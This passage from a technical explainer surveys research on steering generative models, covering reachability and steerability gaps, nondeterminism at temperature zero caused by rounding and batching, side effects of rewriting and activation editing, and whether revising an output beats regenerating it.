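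For a single opening, the estimate is guaranteed to have at least a 95 per cent chance of including every bin that comes up at least 5 per cent of the time, whatever the model's internal workings. The 5 per cent floor excludes the very rare outputs that made a language model's literal producible set almost unlimited. But the guarantee covers only the inputs, openings and scoring function that the experimenter chose. If a value is missing from the estimate, those inputs rarely produce it, but a cleverer prompt might. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the scoring function measures formality correctly.

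Cheng and colleagues applied the method to three small language models from 2025. In the formality task, they requested a story with a particular formality score, then told the model after each attempt what it had scored and whether to be more or less formal. Other tasks requested strings of 1 to 10 characters, sentences with a given average word length, and odd or even numbers. The table gives the percentage of requested values that fell in the estimated controllable set after five turns, when the first request included five examples and the models decoded greedily:

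| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| String length | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Average word length | 18 | 7 | 61 |
| Odd or even number | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Without examples, none of the three covered the full range of formality. Larger models in the Qwen3 family covered more of it, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random outputs. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the scores are probably a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

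SmolLM3-3B scored 0 for odd and even numbers despite high average accuracy, because a value leaves the estimated controllable set if the model fails to reach it from even one of the sampled openings. With random sampling instead of greedy decoding, all three models scored 100, although their answers matched the requests less well. Reachability doesn't depend on the request, so if a user asks for an even number and the model writes 7, "odd" still counts as reachable.

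Image saturation is an even clearer case. Two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range from grey to vivid, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The researchers therefore measure calibration, meaning how closely outputs match requests, separately from controllability. FLUX-s did better at counting. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects, it had correlations above 0.9 and a median error of about 3.5 objects. Location was harder, and the models tended to put objects in the centre regardless of the location requested.

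### What the measures assume about the user

The steerability gap depends on users' skill. In *AtelierEval*, skilled users got much better results from GPT-Image-1 than novices did, so the same model can have a much larger gap for some users than for others. Teaching people to write better prompts would narrow the gap without changing the model. Reachability, by contrast, requires only that a suitable input exists among those allowed, even if no one would think of it.

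The two measures can differ widely. The lighthouse model has a steerability gap of zero, but it can reach only one value on any scale, so it is almost uncontrollable.

Combining these ideas can show where a user's loss comes from. In the children's book example, the best picture the model could produce earned 8, and the user got one that earned 5. Suppose the user's own reward serves as the measured value, the prompt box accepts only one sentence, and no one-sentence prompt can get a picture worth more than 7. Then 1 point of the 3-point steerability gap comes from the one-sentence limit, and 2 points come from the user not finding the best sentence. A box that accepts longer prompts could recover the first point, and practice or help with wording could recover the other two.

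Both measures assume a fixed goal and a judge other than the user. Vafa and colleagues use outside raters, while Cheng and colleagues use a scoring function. Neither measure can show whether a retirement toast would make Taylor feel appreciated in the way the speaker intended.

### When only the user knows the goal

Researchers can still compare two ways of steering without knowing the user's goal. In the *DimSteer* study, 16 participants each wrote with both ordinary prompts and adjustable style controls, and one task used an open-ended prompt specific to the participant. Both interfaces ran the same model, so any difference reflected the method of steering rather than the model's capability. But this comparison cannot show how far the text written with the better interface fell short of the best text the model could have produced for that person.

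One way to estimate that shortfall is to keep searching after the user stops. Experienced prompters and automatic prompt rewriters could generate many more outputs from the same model, and the user would rate them alongside their own. If the user gave their own output 5 and the best alternative 7, the steerability gap would be at least 2, and larger if the search missed a better output. Seeing the alternatives might change what the user wants, though.

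It is still unclear whether a search like this can recover the steerability gap for a private goal. Researchers could first test it on goals they know. Participants would study a picture sampled from the model and then try to recreate it from memory, while a search team who had never seen the picture looked for better results. The method would work in this setting if its estimates approached the known gap as the search widened. Participants with their own goals would also rate a fixed set of outputs before and after seeing the alternatives. If their ratings stayed the same and the estimated gap stopped growing with further search, that would be good evidence that researchers had measured the original goal rather than changed it.

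## Why outputs are hard to predict and control

Users can fall short of a model's best output because they can't predict what a prompt will produce, or because they can't change one property of the output without changing others. Either problem can occur without the other. Someone who keeps asking for a passage that is harder to read but less formal soon learns to expect a version that is too formal, but still can't prevent it. If an app displayed a random photograph with a brightness slider, users couldn't predict the photograph, but they could change its brightness without changing anything else.

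### Chance and rounding error

Small amounts of randomness add up over a long text. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 99 per cent at every step, the chance that a 200-token answer uses the most likely token every time is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Many deviations from the most likely token only swap one word for a synonym, but an early one can change what the rest of the answer says.

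A temperature of zero removes this randomness, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. It often doesn't, because computers round numbers after each addition, and the rounded total can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* using BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used to run language models. Just above 1, BF16 can represent only numbers about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. But adding 1 to 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

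The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines (2025) found that the main cause is the changing number of requests that an online service processes together. This batch grows and shrinks with demand, and the software adds numbers in an order that depends on its size. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish their additions in an unpredictable order, but the same batch gives exactly the same result every time. Users can't see or control who shares their batch. With standard software, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. With software that keeps the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical, though in one test a job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

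Rounding changes the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran 32,640 prediction steps through a small model, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The leading token changed in 62 steps, or 0.19 per cent. In all 62, the raw scores of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05, as they did in only 4.3 per cent of all steps. If these changes were independent, a 200-token answer would have about a 32 per cent chance of containing at least one.

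In another of their tests, on school maths problems, 53.8 per cent of answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes. Training that widened the gap between the top two tokens reduced this to 38.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

A quick check can easily miss the effect of batching on a model's output. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the top two tokens in about 54 per cent of steps when sequences were 256 tokens long, and in none when they were 512 tokens long. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt on the model Qwen3-8B, alone and in four different batches. The answer changed only in the batch of eight, starting at the 58th token, so a test of only the larger batches would have shown no change.

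These differences can affect whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In one case, a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. For a small model that writes out long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation of its answer length for a given question averaged about 9,200 tokens.

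That is an extreme case, since the competition has only 30 questions. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. Switching to 32-bit numbers removed all the variation on the competition, but these numbers take twice the memory.

Operators can now make outputs repeatable if they accept slower generation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that always adds numbers in the same order. In one test of 50 trials, the ordinary version produced 18 different outputs and the new version produced one. The average slowdown was about 34 per cent. Above temperature zero, the new version still gives the same text whenever the prompt and seed are the same.

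Repeatability helps users get a good output again or find out what caused a change, but it doesn't help them predict the output of a prompt they have never run.

### How much does wording matter?

Researchers usually measure sensitivity to wording by rephrasing a set of test questions and checking whether a model's score changes. Part of the change can come from the scoring. For example, if the scoring program looks for a letter after the word "Answer", a new phrasing might lead the model to write "the second option is correct", which the program would mark wrong.

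*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid scoring of this kind with grading by another language model. It measured how consistent the ranking of openly available models was across prompts on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The average rank correlation was 0.30 with rigid scoring and 0.92 with a language model as judge, where 1 would mean that every prompt gave the same ranking. Results also varied little between prompts when the scoring rules were well designed, so the improvement didn't depend on using a language model.

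A language model used as a judge may itself be sensitive to wording, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out, and researchers need to measure this before they rely on the judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges that grade how well models use software tools, found that minor changes to one judge's instructions moved its agreement score by 1 to 5 percentage points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6 points across 3,771 records. With another pairing of judge and model, the effect of the prompt's format differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction, so there is no standard correction to apply.

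Even a perfect grader of correctness would miss much of what matters in writing. Two answers to a science question can both be correct and still differ in length, tone and order. A stable score shows that rephrasing a prompt rarely changes whether the model answers correctly, which is useful to someone who wants a fact. But it is little help in predicting whether a small change to a request for a retirement toast will produce different jokes.

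### Guessing from past answers

People also predict what a model will do from what they have seen it do. This often works with other people, but a model's abilities may not be related in the same way. Someone who can explain a difficult clause in a contract can almost certainly count the clauses, while a model that can explain the clause may miscount them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected data on how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how well it will answer another. These judgements followed predictable patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them.

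A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 10, so a model is worth using only if it is right more than about 91 per cent of the time. A weak model gets 95 per cent of routine questions right and fails so obviously on hard ones that people use it only for routine work. Their expected gain from a routine question is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 points. A stronger model gets 98 per cent of routine questions and 85 per cent of hard ones right, and people trust it with both because its answers are fluent. Their expected gain from one question of each type is (0.98 − 0.20) + (0.85 − 1.50) = 0.13 points. The stronger model is more accurate on both types, but its users gain less because they also rely on it for hard questions, where its accuracy is below 91 per cent.

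The study looked at people on average and at inferences from a single question. People may also have become better at judging models since 2024, as they have gained experience with them. But users may make the same kind of inference when steering a model. For example, a user who has seen a model make one text harder to read and another less formal may assume that it can do both to the same text.

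### Measuring unwanted changes

Chang and colleagues' test of rewriting measures control separately from prediction. It places each text in a "goal space" whose axes are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each scaled from 0 to 1. On each axis, 0 and 1 mark the ends of the range that covers the middle 95 per cent of a large collection of texts. This range is grade 2.8 to 12.9 for reading difficulty and 78 to 1,509 words for length.

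Let *s* be the position of the source text, *g* the user's goal and *o* the output. Then

steering error = ‖*g* − *o*‖

miscalibration = |(*g* − *o*) · (*g* − *s*)| ÷ ‖*g* − *s*‖²

orthogonality = ‖(*g* − *o*)⊥‖ ÷ ‖*o* − *s*‖

The double bars mean length, and ⊥ marks the part at right angles to the requested change. Steering error is the straight-line distance between the output and the goal. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a share of the change the user wanted. Orthogonality measures side effects, which are changes in properties the user didn't ask to change, relative to how far the text moved.

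Suppose a text starts at (0.4, 0.5), where the first number is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the goal is (0.7, 0.5). That would raise the reading level from about grade 6.8 to grade 9.9. The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.8).

- The output misses the goal by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
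- The user wanted difficulty to rise by 0.3 and it fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 0.33.
- The text moved √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 in all, of which 0.3 was sideways, so orthogonality is 0.3 ÷ 0.36 = 0.83.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the change the user requested and the change they got. Here the angle is about 56 degrees. The measure depends only on direction, so a tiny change perpendicular to the request gets the worst possible score, 1, while a large change can score well despite a noticeable side effect. A model that returns the source text untouched avoids side effects, but its miscalibration is 1 because it has made none of the requested change.

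### What the rewriting study found

The main test had 2,048 requests, pairing each of 64 source texts with 32 goals. The texts came from news articles, Reddit posts, English novels and summaries of television episodes. Each request specified changes to three properties and left the fourth alone. A typical request was for a longer, more formal version with less varied language, with "slightly" or "much" added for small or large changes. Because these words are vague, the scoring grouped changes into the same broad sizes. The goals covered the possible combinations of changes as evenly as possible, so unusual ones, such as more formal but shorter, counted as much as common ones.

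Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452. Choosing a random level for every property gave 0.770, so the model responded to the requests but was still far from the goals. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at changing properties by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Side effects decreased much less. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model tested, at 0.718, or about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Its typical rewrite therefore changed the text about as much in ways the user hadn't requested as in the way they had.

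Some properties seem to be entangled, meaning that changing one tends to change another. When asked to make texts harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B generally made them more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions. Difficult texts are often formal in ordinary writing, and the model appears to have learned to associate the two. The formulas for difficulty and formality allow a text to be both difficult and informal, so they don't force this result.

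Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare each original with its rewrite, and checked whether its answers matched the formulas on the direction of the change. They matched 84 per cent of the time for length, 73 per cent for difficulty and for formality, and 67 per cent for variety of vocabulary, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. The formulas measure something real, but readers may not notice some of the side effects the formulas detect. An 8-billion-parameter model is a weak substitute for a panel of people. All the rewriting models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well have smaller errors.

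### Better prompts, more drafts and further training

To limit side effects, the study's standard prompt for Llama 3.1 8B included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. Removing that instruction and adding specific advice, such as combining short sentences, reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction may have kept the model from fully making the changes the user wanted. Other prompts included an instruction to plan the edits first. Some prompts reduced side effects a little, but median orthogonality stayed high with all of them.

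Generating several drafts and keeping the best worked better. With four drafts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than any model achieved with a single draft, and its median orthogonality fell to 0.673. The model could therefore produce good rewrites, but they were uncommon. Each further doubling of the number of drafts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 drafts could not have brought it below about 0.25. Picking the best draft also requires a numerical goal, which real users rarely have.

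The researchers then fine-tuned the same model with reinforcement learning, using steering error as the penalty. This part of the study covered only difficulty and formality, and each request changed one and left the other alone. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on texts the model hadn't trained on:

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
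| Original model, best of 128 drafts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error cut the average error by 60 per cent and did better than choosing from 128 drafts. Almost all the improvement came from changing the requested property by the right amount. Average orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.

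The original model's low orthogonality is partly misleading, because the model often barely changed the text. It copied the source word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases, while the trained model never did. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlapping wording, the average similarity between source and rewrite fell from 0.864 to 0.529 after training. The trained model made much larger changes with roughly the same share of side effects, which is more useful than hardly changing the text.

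Training a model to reduce only one part of the error, either miscalibration or side effects, made the other part worse. The model penalised only for miscalibration had more than twice the side effects of the original model. The model penalised only for side effects had a miscalibration of 1.463, which is worse than if it had returned every text unchanged.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both properties, which it had not seen in training. They report that the gap in orthogonality between requests that follow the usual correlation and requests that go against it shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, and they take this as a sign that the properties had become less entangled. But the gap closed mainly because orthogonality worsened on the easier requests, which follow the correlation, from 0.216 to 0.322. On the harder requests it barely improved, from 0.330 to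 0.317. Some of the worsening may have occurred because the model stopped copying, but these figures are weak evidence that it had learned to control the two properties independently.

### Side effects of editing activations

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation editing is a more precise way to change one property. They used SteerScope, a set of 15 measures of steering's intended effect and side effects, to compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small Gemma 2 models from Google. Each method was meant to make answers express a chosen concept. A language model graded how clearly the answers did so from 0 to 2, and other tests checked for losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities.

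No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of two prompting methods without also causing larger side effects on average. That method used a language model to write a short instruction for each concept. These are some of the results for the smaller Gemma model on English prompts, all on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
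|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, a learned activation edit | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Adding a difference of average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR, which adjusts the strength of the edit at each token, had the largest effect but made answers much less relevant. Simply adding the difference between average activations did badly on both effect and relevance. The main attraction of activation editing is that users can increase its strength continuously, which is hard to do with words. But increasing the strength generally increased the side effects too.

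Some weak edits improved abilities they weren't aimed at, and reversing the edit removed or reversed the improvement. If edits only damaged the model, both directions should have made it worse. Yang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the concepts are entangled inside the model, so that changing one also shifts others in a particular direction. Side effects also tended to be worse in languages other than English. Of the 13 methods compared, 11 reduced relevance more when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

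A more careful choice of edit can avoid some of this. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, looked for the edit that replaces one concept with another while disturbing the activations as little as possible. Let *X* be the activations, and let *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ mark whether an example contains the old concept and the new one. The edited activations are *AX* + *b*, where *A* is a matrix and *b* a vector. The method chooses them to minimise the average squared change

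E‖*AX* + *b* − *X*‖²

subject to

Cov(*AX* + *b*, *Z*₁) = Cov(*X*, *Z*₂)

Covariance, written Cov, measures how two quantities vary together. Under this condition, examples of the old concept take on the linear pattern that the new concept had before the edit. An exact formula gives the best *A* and *b*, so the method needs no trial and error once the covariances have been estimated.

MidSteer was tested by turning horses into motorcycles in the image model SDXL. The ordinary method reverses the part of the activations that separates the two concepts, so it turned horses into motorcycles but also motorcycles into horses. On prompts that asked for a motorcycle, an automatic score for the presence of one fell from 70.7 to 52.9. With MidSteer, the score stayed at 70.7, and horses still became motorcycles. Pictures of cows also changed less than with the ordinary method.

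The difference was larger when the researchers steered a language model, Llama 2 7B, from toxic towards helpful text. At high strength, the ordinary method cut the average score for four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics, from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, and did not reduce toxicity. MidSteer kept the score at 8.48 and reduced toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281. But when the researchers turned violent images into peaceful ones at high strength, MidSteer altered the pictures more overall than the ordinary method did, although it removed more of the violence.

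These results show that some side effects come from crude editing and are avoidable. They don't overturn SteerScope's finding about prompts, because its 23 methods did not include MidSteer, and Gaintseva and colleagues compared MidSteer mainly with other ways of editing activations. The mathematical guarantee also concerns the average change in activations, and a small change in activations could still have a large effect on the text or image.

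### Separating many properties at once

Real requests involve far more than two properties. An editor who wants to shorten a magazine article may also care about its tone, facts, jokes, quotations and order of argument. Two properties form one pair that might be entangled, four form 6 pairs, and ten form 45. If a request can raise, lower or preserve each of ten properties, and must change at least one, there are 59,048 combinations, so no training set is likely to cover them all well.

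Searching through drafts also becomes harder. Suppose a user wants to change one property and keep nine others, and each of the nine has an independent 80 per cent chance of staying close enough. All nine would do so in only about 13 per cent of drafts, even without checking whether the requested change was right. Because the properties are entangled, their chances aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. These calculations also cover only a single rewrite, and errors can build up over repeated revisions of the same text.

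MidSteer's formula can in principle switch several pairs of concepts at once if the concepts being replaced have linearly independent patterns in the activations. But the experiments switched only one pair at a time. Chang and colleagues likewise limited their reinforcement learning to two properties and warn that more could bring new difficulties.

It is therefore unknown whether a model can learn to control many entangled properties independently. This is hard to test, partly because some combinations may be impossible for anyone to achieve. No writer can halve the length of a dense technical summary and keep every detail, so failure at that task would not be evidence that the model lacks this ability.

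A convincing test would first have people write the rewrites, to establish which combinations of properties are possible. Researchers would then train a model on requests that change one or two of about ten properties, and test it on larger, unseen combinations, including many that go against the usual correlations. They would evaluate the results using both formulas and readers' judgments. The properties would count as separable if unwanted changes shrank in absolute size while the requested changes stayed accurate, and if the hardest combinations improved without the easy ones getting worse. If errors kept growing as researchers added properties, even on combinations people had managed, that would suggest a limit in the training method or the model.

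## Refining an output compared with regenerating it

If a model rewrites a passage too formally, the user can discard the result and ask again, or ask the model to fix it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, found that about 10 per cent of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, were requests for some kind of revision.

The four ways to get another version of an output differ in what the model receives as input. Let *x* be the request, *y* the earlier output and *f* feedback from a user, a test or another outside source.

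| Operation | The model is given | It can keep | It can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | *x* | nothing specific to *y* | accidents of *y*, but not habits that *x* brings out |
| Rewording | a new request, *x*′ | only what *x*′ describes | accidents and habits |
| Self-refinement | *x* and *y* | any part of *y* | faults the model finds itself |
| Guided refinement | *x*, *y* and *f* | any part of *y* | also faults that *f* points out |

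Suppose a draft of Taylor's retirement toast has a perfect opening line and a joke about the divorce. Regeneration will almost certainly lose the line and may produce another divorce joke. Adding "don't mention the divorce" to the request should remove the joke, but the line goes too. With self-refinement, the model can keep the line, but it has no particular reason to cut the joke. In guided refinement the user can say "keep the opening, cut the divorce joke". (With images, reusing the seed can also preserve the layout.)

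Outside information can also affect which output is selected. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) defines two procedures for refining code. One uses no test and returns the last version. The other gives the model the test result before each revision and returns a version that passed. A program can also use the same test to choose among fresh drafts without showing the model any results, so an experiment described as having "no feedback" may still use outside information to choose its output.

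### Redoing part of an output

Partial regeneration keeps some of an output and replaces the rest. Kang, Yoon and Ahn (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling in Diffusion Models through Iterative Partial Refinement*, tried it on Sudoku grids made of images of handwritten digits, with at most 26 of the 81 cells given as clues. Their diffusion model can generate some cells while treating others as finished. After it fills a grid, each round of refinement picks a quarter of the non-clue cells at random, with no information about which are wrong, replaces them with noise and generates them again to fit the rest.

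The share of valid grids rose from 55.8 to 75.0 per cent over 50 rounds of refinement. The model fills the first cells with few others to guide it, but in later rounds it has a nearly complete grid around them. The share reached 72.6 per cent when each round redid only a tenth of the cells, but fell to 54.2 per cent, slightly worse than no refinement, when each round redid half. Kang and colleagues suggest that removing half the grid discards too much correct context along with the mistakes. Redoing the same quarter every time raised the share only to 57.0 per cent.

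Fifty rounds that each regenerate a quarter of the grid take about as much computation as generating 12.5 extra grids. With a program to check the Sudoku rules, it might be better to generate 13 complete grids and keep a valid one. If each grid had an independent 55.8 per cent chance of being valid, at least one would be valid more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower, since the model probably fails repeatedly on the same hard puzzles. Partial regeneration is therefore most attractive when the result is hard to check.

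### Can revision without feedback help?

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, give a general argument against self-refinement. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A model produces its first output from the request, what it learned in training, and random numbers.
2. The random numbers have nothing to do with what this user wants. Given the request and the model, the first output therefore adds no information about the target.
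3. A revision without outside input depends only on the request, the model, the first output and more random numbers.
4. Such a revision therefore cannot reduce uncertainty about the target.

If *T* is the target and *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, then for a given model

*H*(*T* | *x*, *y*) = *H*(*T* | *x*)

Suppose four toasts fit the request and are equally likely to be the one the user wants. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and it stays at 2 bits after the model writes one of them. If the user rejects that toast, three remain and the uncertainty falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

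The equation is correct, but it doesn't show that revision is useless, because entropy measures what would remain unknown to an ideal reasoner with unlimited time. A mathematical question usually determines its answer, so *H*(*T* | *x*) is zero before the model writes anything, and the only difficulty is computing the answer. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking a guess of 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. A model that writes down a guess and then checks it may reach the right answer more often, even without new information from outside. The Sudoku program improved its grids in a similar way, by making fuller use of the rules it had learned in training.

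The argument is stronger when it concerns unstated intent. However long a model thinks about the prompt "write a funny five-minute toast for Taylor's retirement", it can't work out whether Taylor jokes about the divorce. A second pass might apply general knowledge that the first neglected, such as that most people would avoid the subject, but beyond that the model needs more information from the user. If the user hasn't decided what they want, there is no intent yet for the model to infer.

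### People revising the same answers

Tao and colleagues' experiment shows that models' failures can't be due only to a lack of information. People and five language models did three tasks, then saw an earlier answer and could change it. Neither group received outside feedback, yet the people improved.

One task was to guess the score, from 1 to 10, that accompanied each of 908 film reviews. People's mean squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00 on the second pass, while every model's error rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rose from 1.59 to 2.06, so it began well ahead of the average person and ended slightly behind. A second task was to match 709 answers to maths questions with the reasoning behind them. People's accuracy rose from 83.0 to 88.0 per cent, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points. The accuracy of the newer GPT-5.2, tested separately, fell from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent.

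The researchers also had the models answer again without seeing their first answers. On the maths task, seeing the first answer made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 2 points. On the third task, about the order of events, Claude scored significantly higher when it saw its earlier answer (54.8 per cent against 53.0), although the paper's text mistakenly reports no significant gains. The instructions may have caused some of the harm on film reviews, because the researchers presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked whether the model agreed. A more neutral prompt reduced the harm but did not remove it.

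Models could often detect their wrong maths answers, changing them between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, but frequently to another wrong answer. When told whether each answer was right, but not given the solution, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3 per cent of its mistakes and Llama 3.1 405B corrected 16.8 per cent. With four options, guessing among the remaining three would correct 33.3 per cent. Models kept at least 97 per cent of the answers they were told were right, so the feedback did reliably stop them from spoiling good answers.

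### Anchoring on the first attempt

A model can do worse with its failed attempt in view than without it. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this on 378 short programming problems with three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. After a failed first attempt, a model could retry up to eight times and stopped when a program passed the tests. Some retries repeated the original request. Others also included the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong, which served as a placebo for real feedback. The remaining conditions replaced the notice with actual test results, either alone or with an instruction to diagnose the fault first. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

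| Added to the request | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The smallest model solved 56.6 per cent of problems on its first attempt. Test feedback appears to have raised that figure by 12.2 points, but simply asking again raised it by 18.3. Real test results were not significantly better than the placebo for any of the three models.

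The likely cause is anchoring, where the model stays close to an earlier attempt because that attempt is in its context. When the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 per cent without it. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding two solved programs from other problems had no significant effect.

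Anchoring does less harm when first attempts are better. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 20.1 per cent of problems on its first attempt, and it scored 13.8 points lower when shown its failed program with the placebo notice than when asked again. The 7B Qwen model solved 70.9 per cent at first and scored only 1.9 points lower. Across six combinations of model and number format, the correlation between first-attempt accuracy and the effect of seeing the program was 0.96, though six data points are too few to establish a general rule.

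Anchoring also affects models that reason at length before answering. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent attempts generally beat successive revisions on competition maths and programming. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as accurate with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in its context as with none, so length was again not the problem. But when the context contained its earlier solutions, it spent fewer tokens on reasoning and wrote programs that were more alike. On one maths problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 twice in a row with almost the same reasoning.

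Better feedback narrowed the gap. A model given only each problem's example tests could get stuck on one failure, or pass every example with a program that was still wrong. When Gu and colleagues supplied errors from the full set of hidden tests, revision did as well as independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter model. Few users have such a complete set of tests.

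### How much comes from trying again?

A method that makes more attempts has more chances to succeed, so a fair comparison gives each method the same number of attempts. In the reproduction benchmark described earlier, Vafa and colleagues found that participants' fifth image was closer to the goal than their first only 62 per cent of the time. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no progress, and the result for rewritten headlines was not clearly above that.

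People's best attempts had similarity scores 23 per cent higher on average than their first. To see how much of this came from trying different prompts, the researchers asked a language model for variations on each participant's first prompt, without giving it the goal or any of the resulting pictures. With the same number of tries as the person, the model achieved 52 per cent of the human improvement, and with twenty tries it achieved 87 per cent.

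So about half the improvement required no understanding of what had gone wrong. The other half presumably came from comparing pictures with the goal, which gave people a modest advantage. In both cases, the measurement used the goal image to identify the best attempt. A real user would have to look through all twenty pictures to benefit from twenty blind rewrites.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared methods using the same number of generated tokens, including critiques and discarded drafts. The baseline was to ask the same maths question repeatedly and take the most common answer. Across 36 comparisons on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, no method reliably beat the baseline. In ten comparisons the method did reliably worse, and all ten involved the model inspecting its own output. One such method was Self-Refine, in which the model criticised and rewrote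 its answer three times. With the 7B model, it trailed the baseline by 3.6 points on school maths and 6.3 on competition problems.

The smaller models were also bad at choosing among their own answers. On the competition problems, the 3B model was right 52.0 per cent of the time when it picked from eight answers, while taking the most common of the same eight gave 69.3 per cent. At 7B the difference was only 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. The Reflexion method revises an answer only if the model rates it as wrong. The 1.5B model rated its answer correct on every question, so it never revised any.

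Taking the most common answer works only when answers can match exactly, as they can for sums. No two toasts will be identical, so someone still has to read the drafts and choose. Mirzaei's result is a good reason not to use tokens on self-criticism with a small model, but most writers can't take the most common answer instead.

### Larger and newer models

Revision seems to work better relative to regeneration when the model is larger. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave four models up to five attempts at each of 164 programming problems. The models either repaired a program using its error message or wrote five independent programs. Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9 per cent of the problems with independent attempts and 76.8 per cent with repair. Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3 per cent, against 90.9), as did Llama 4 Scout (89.6 per cent, against 86.0). Qwen3 32B solved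 92.7 per cent either way.

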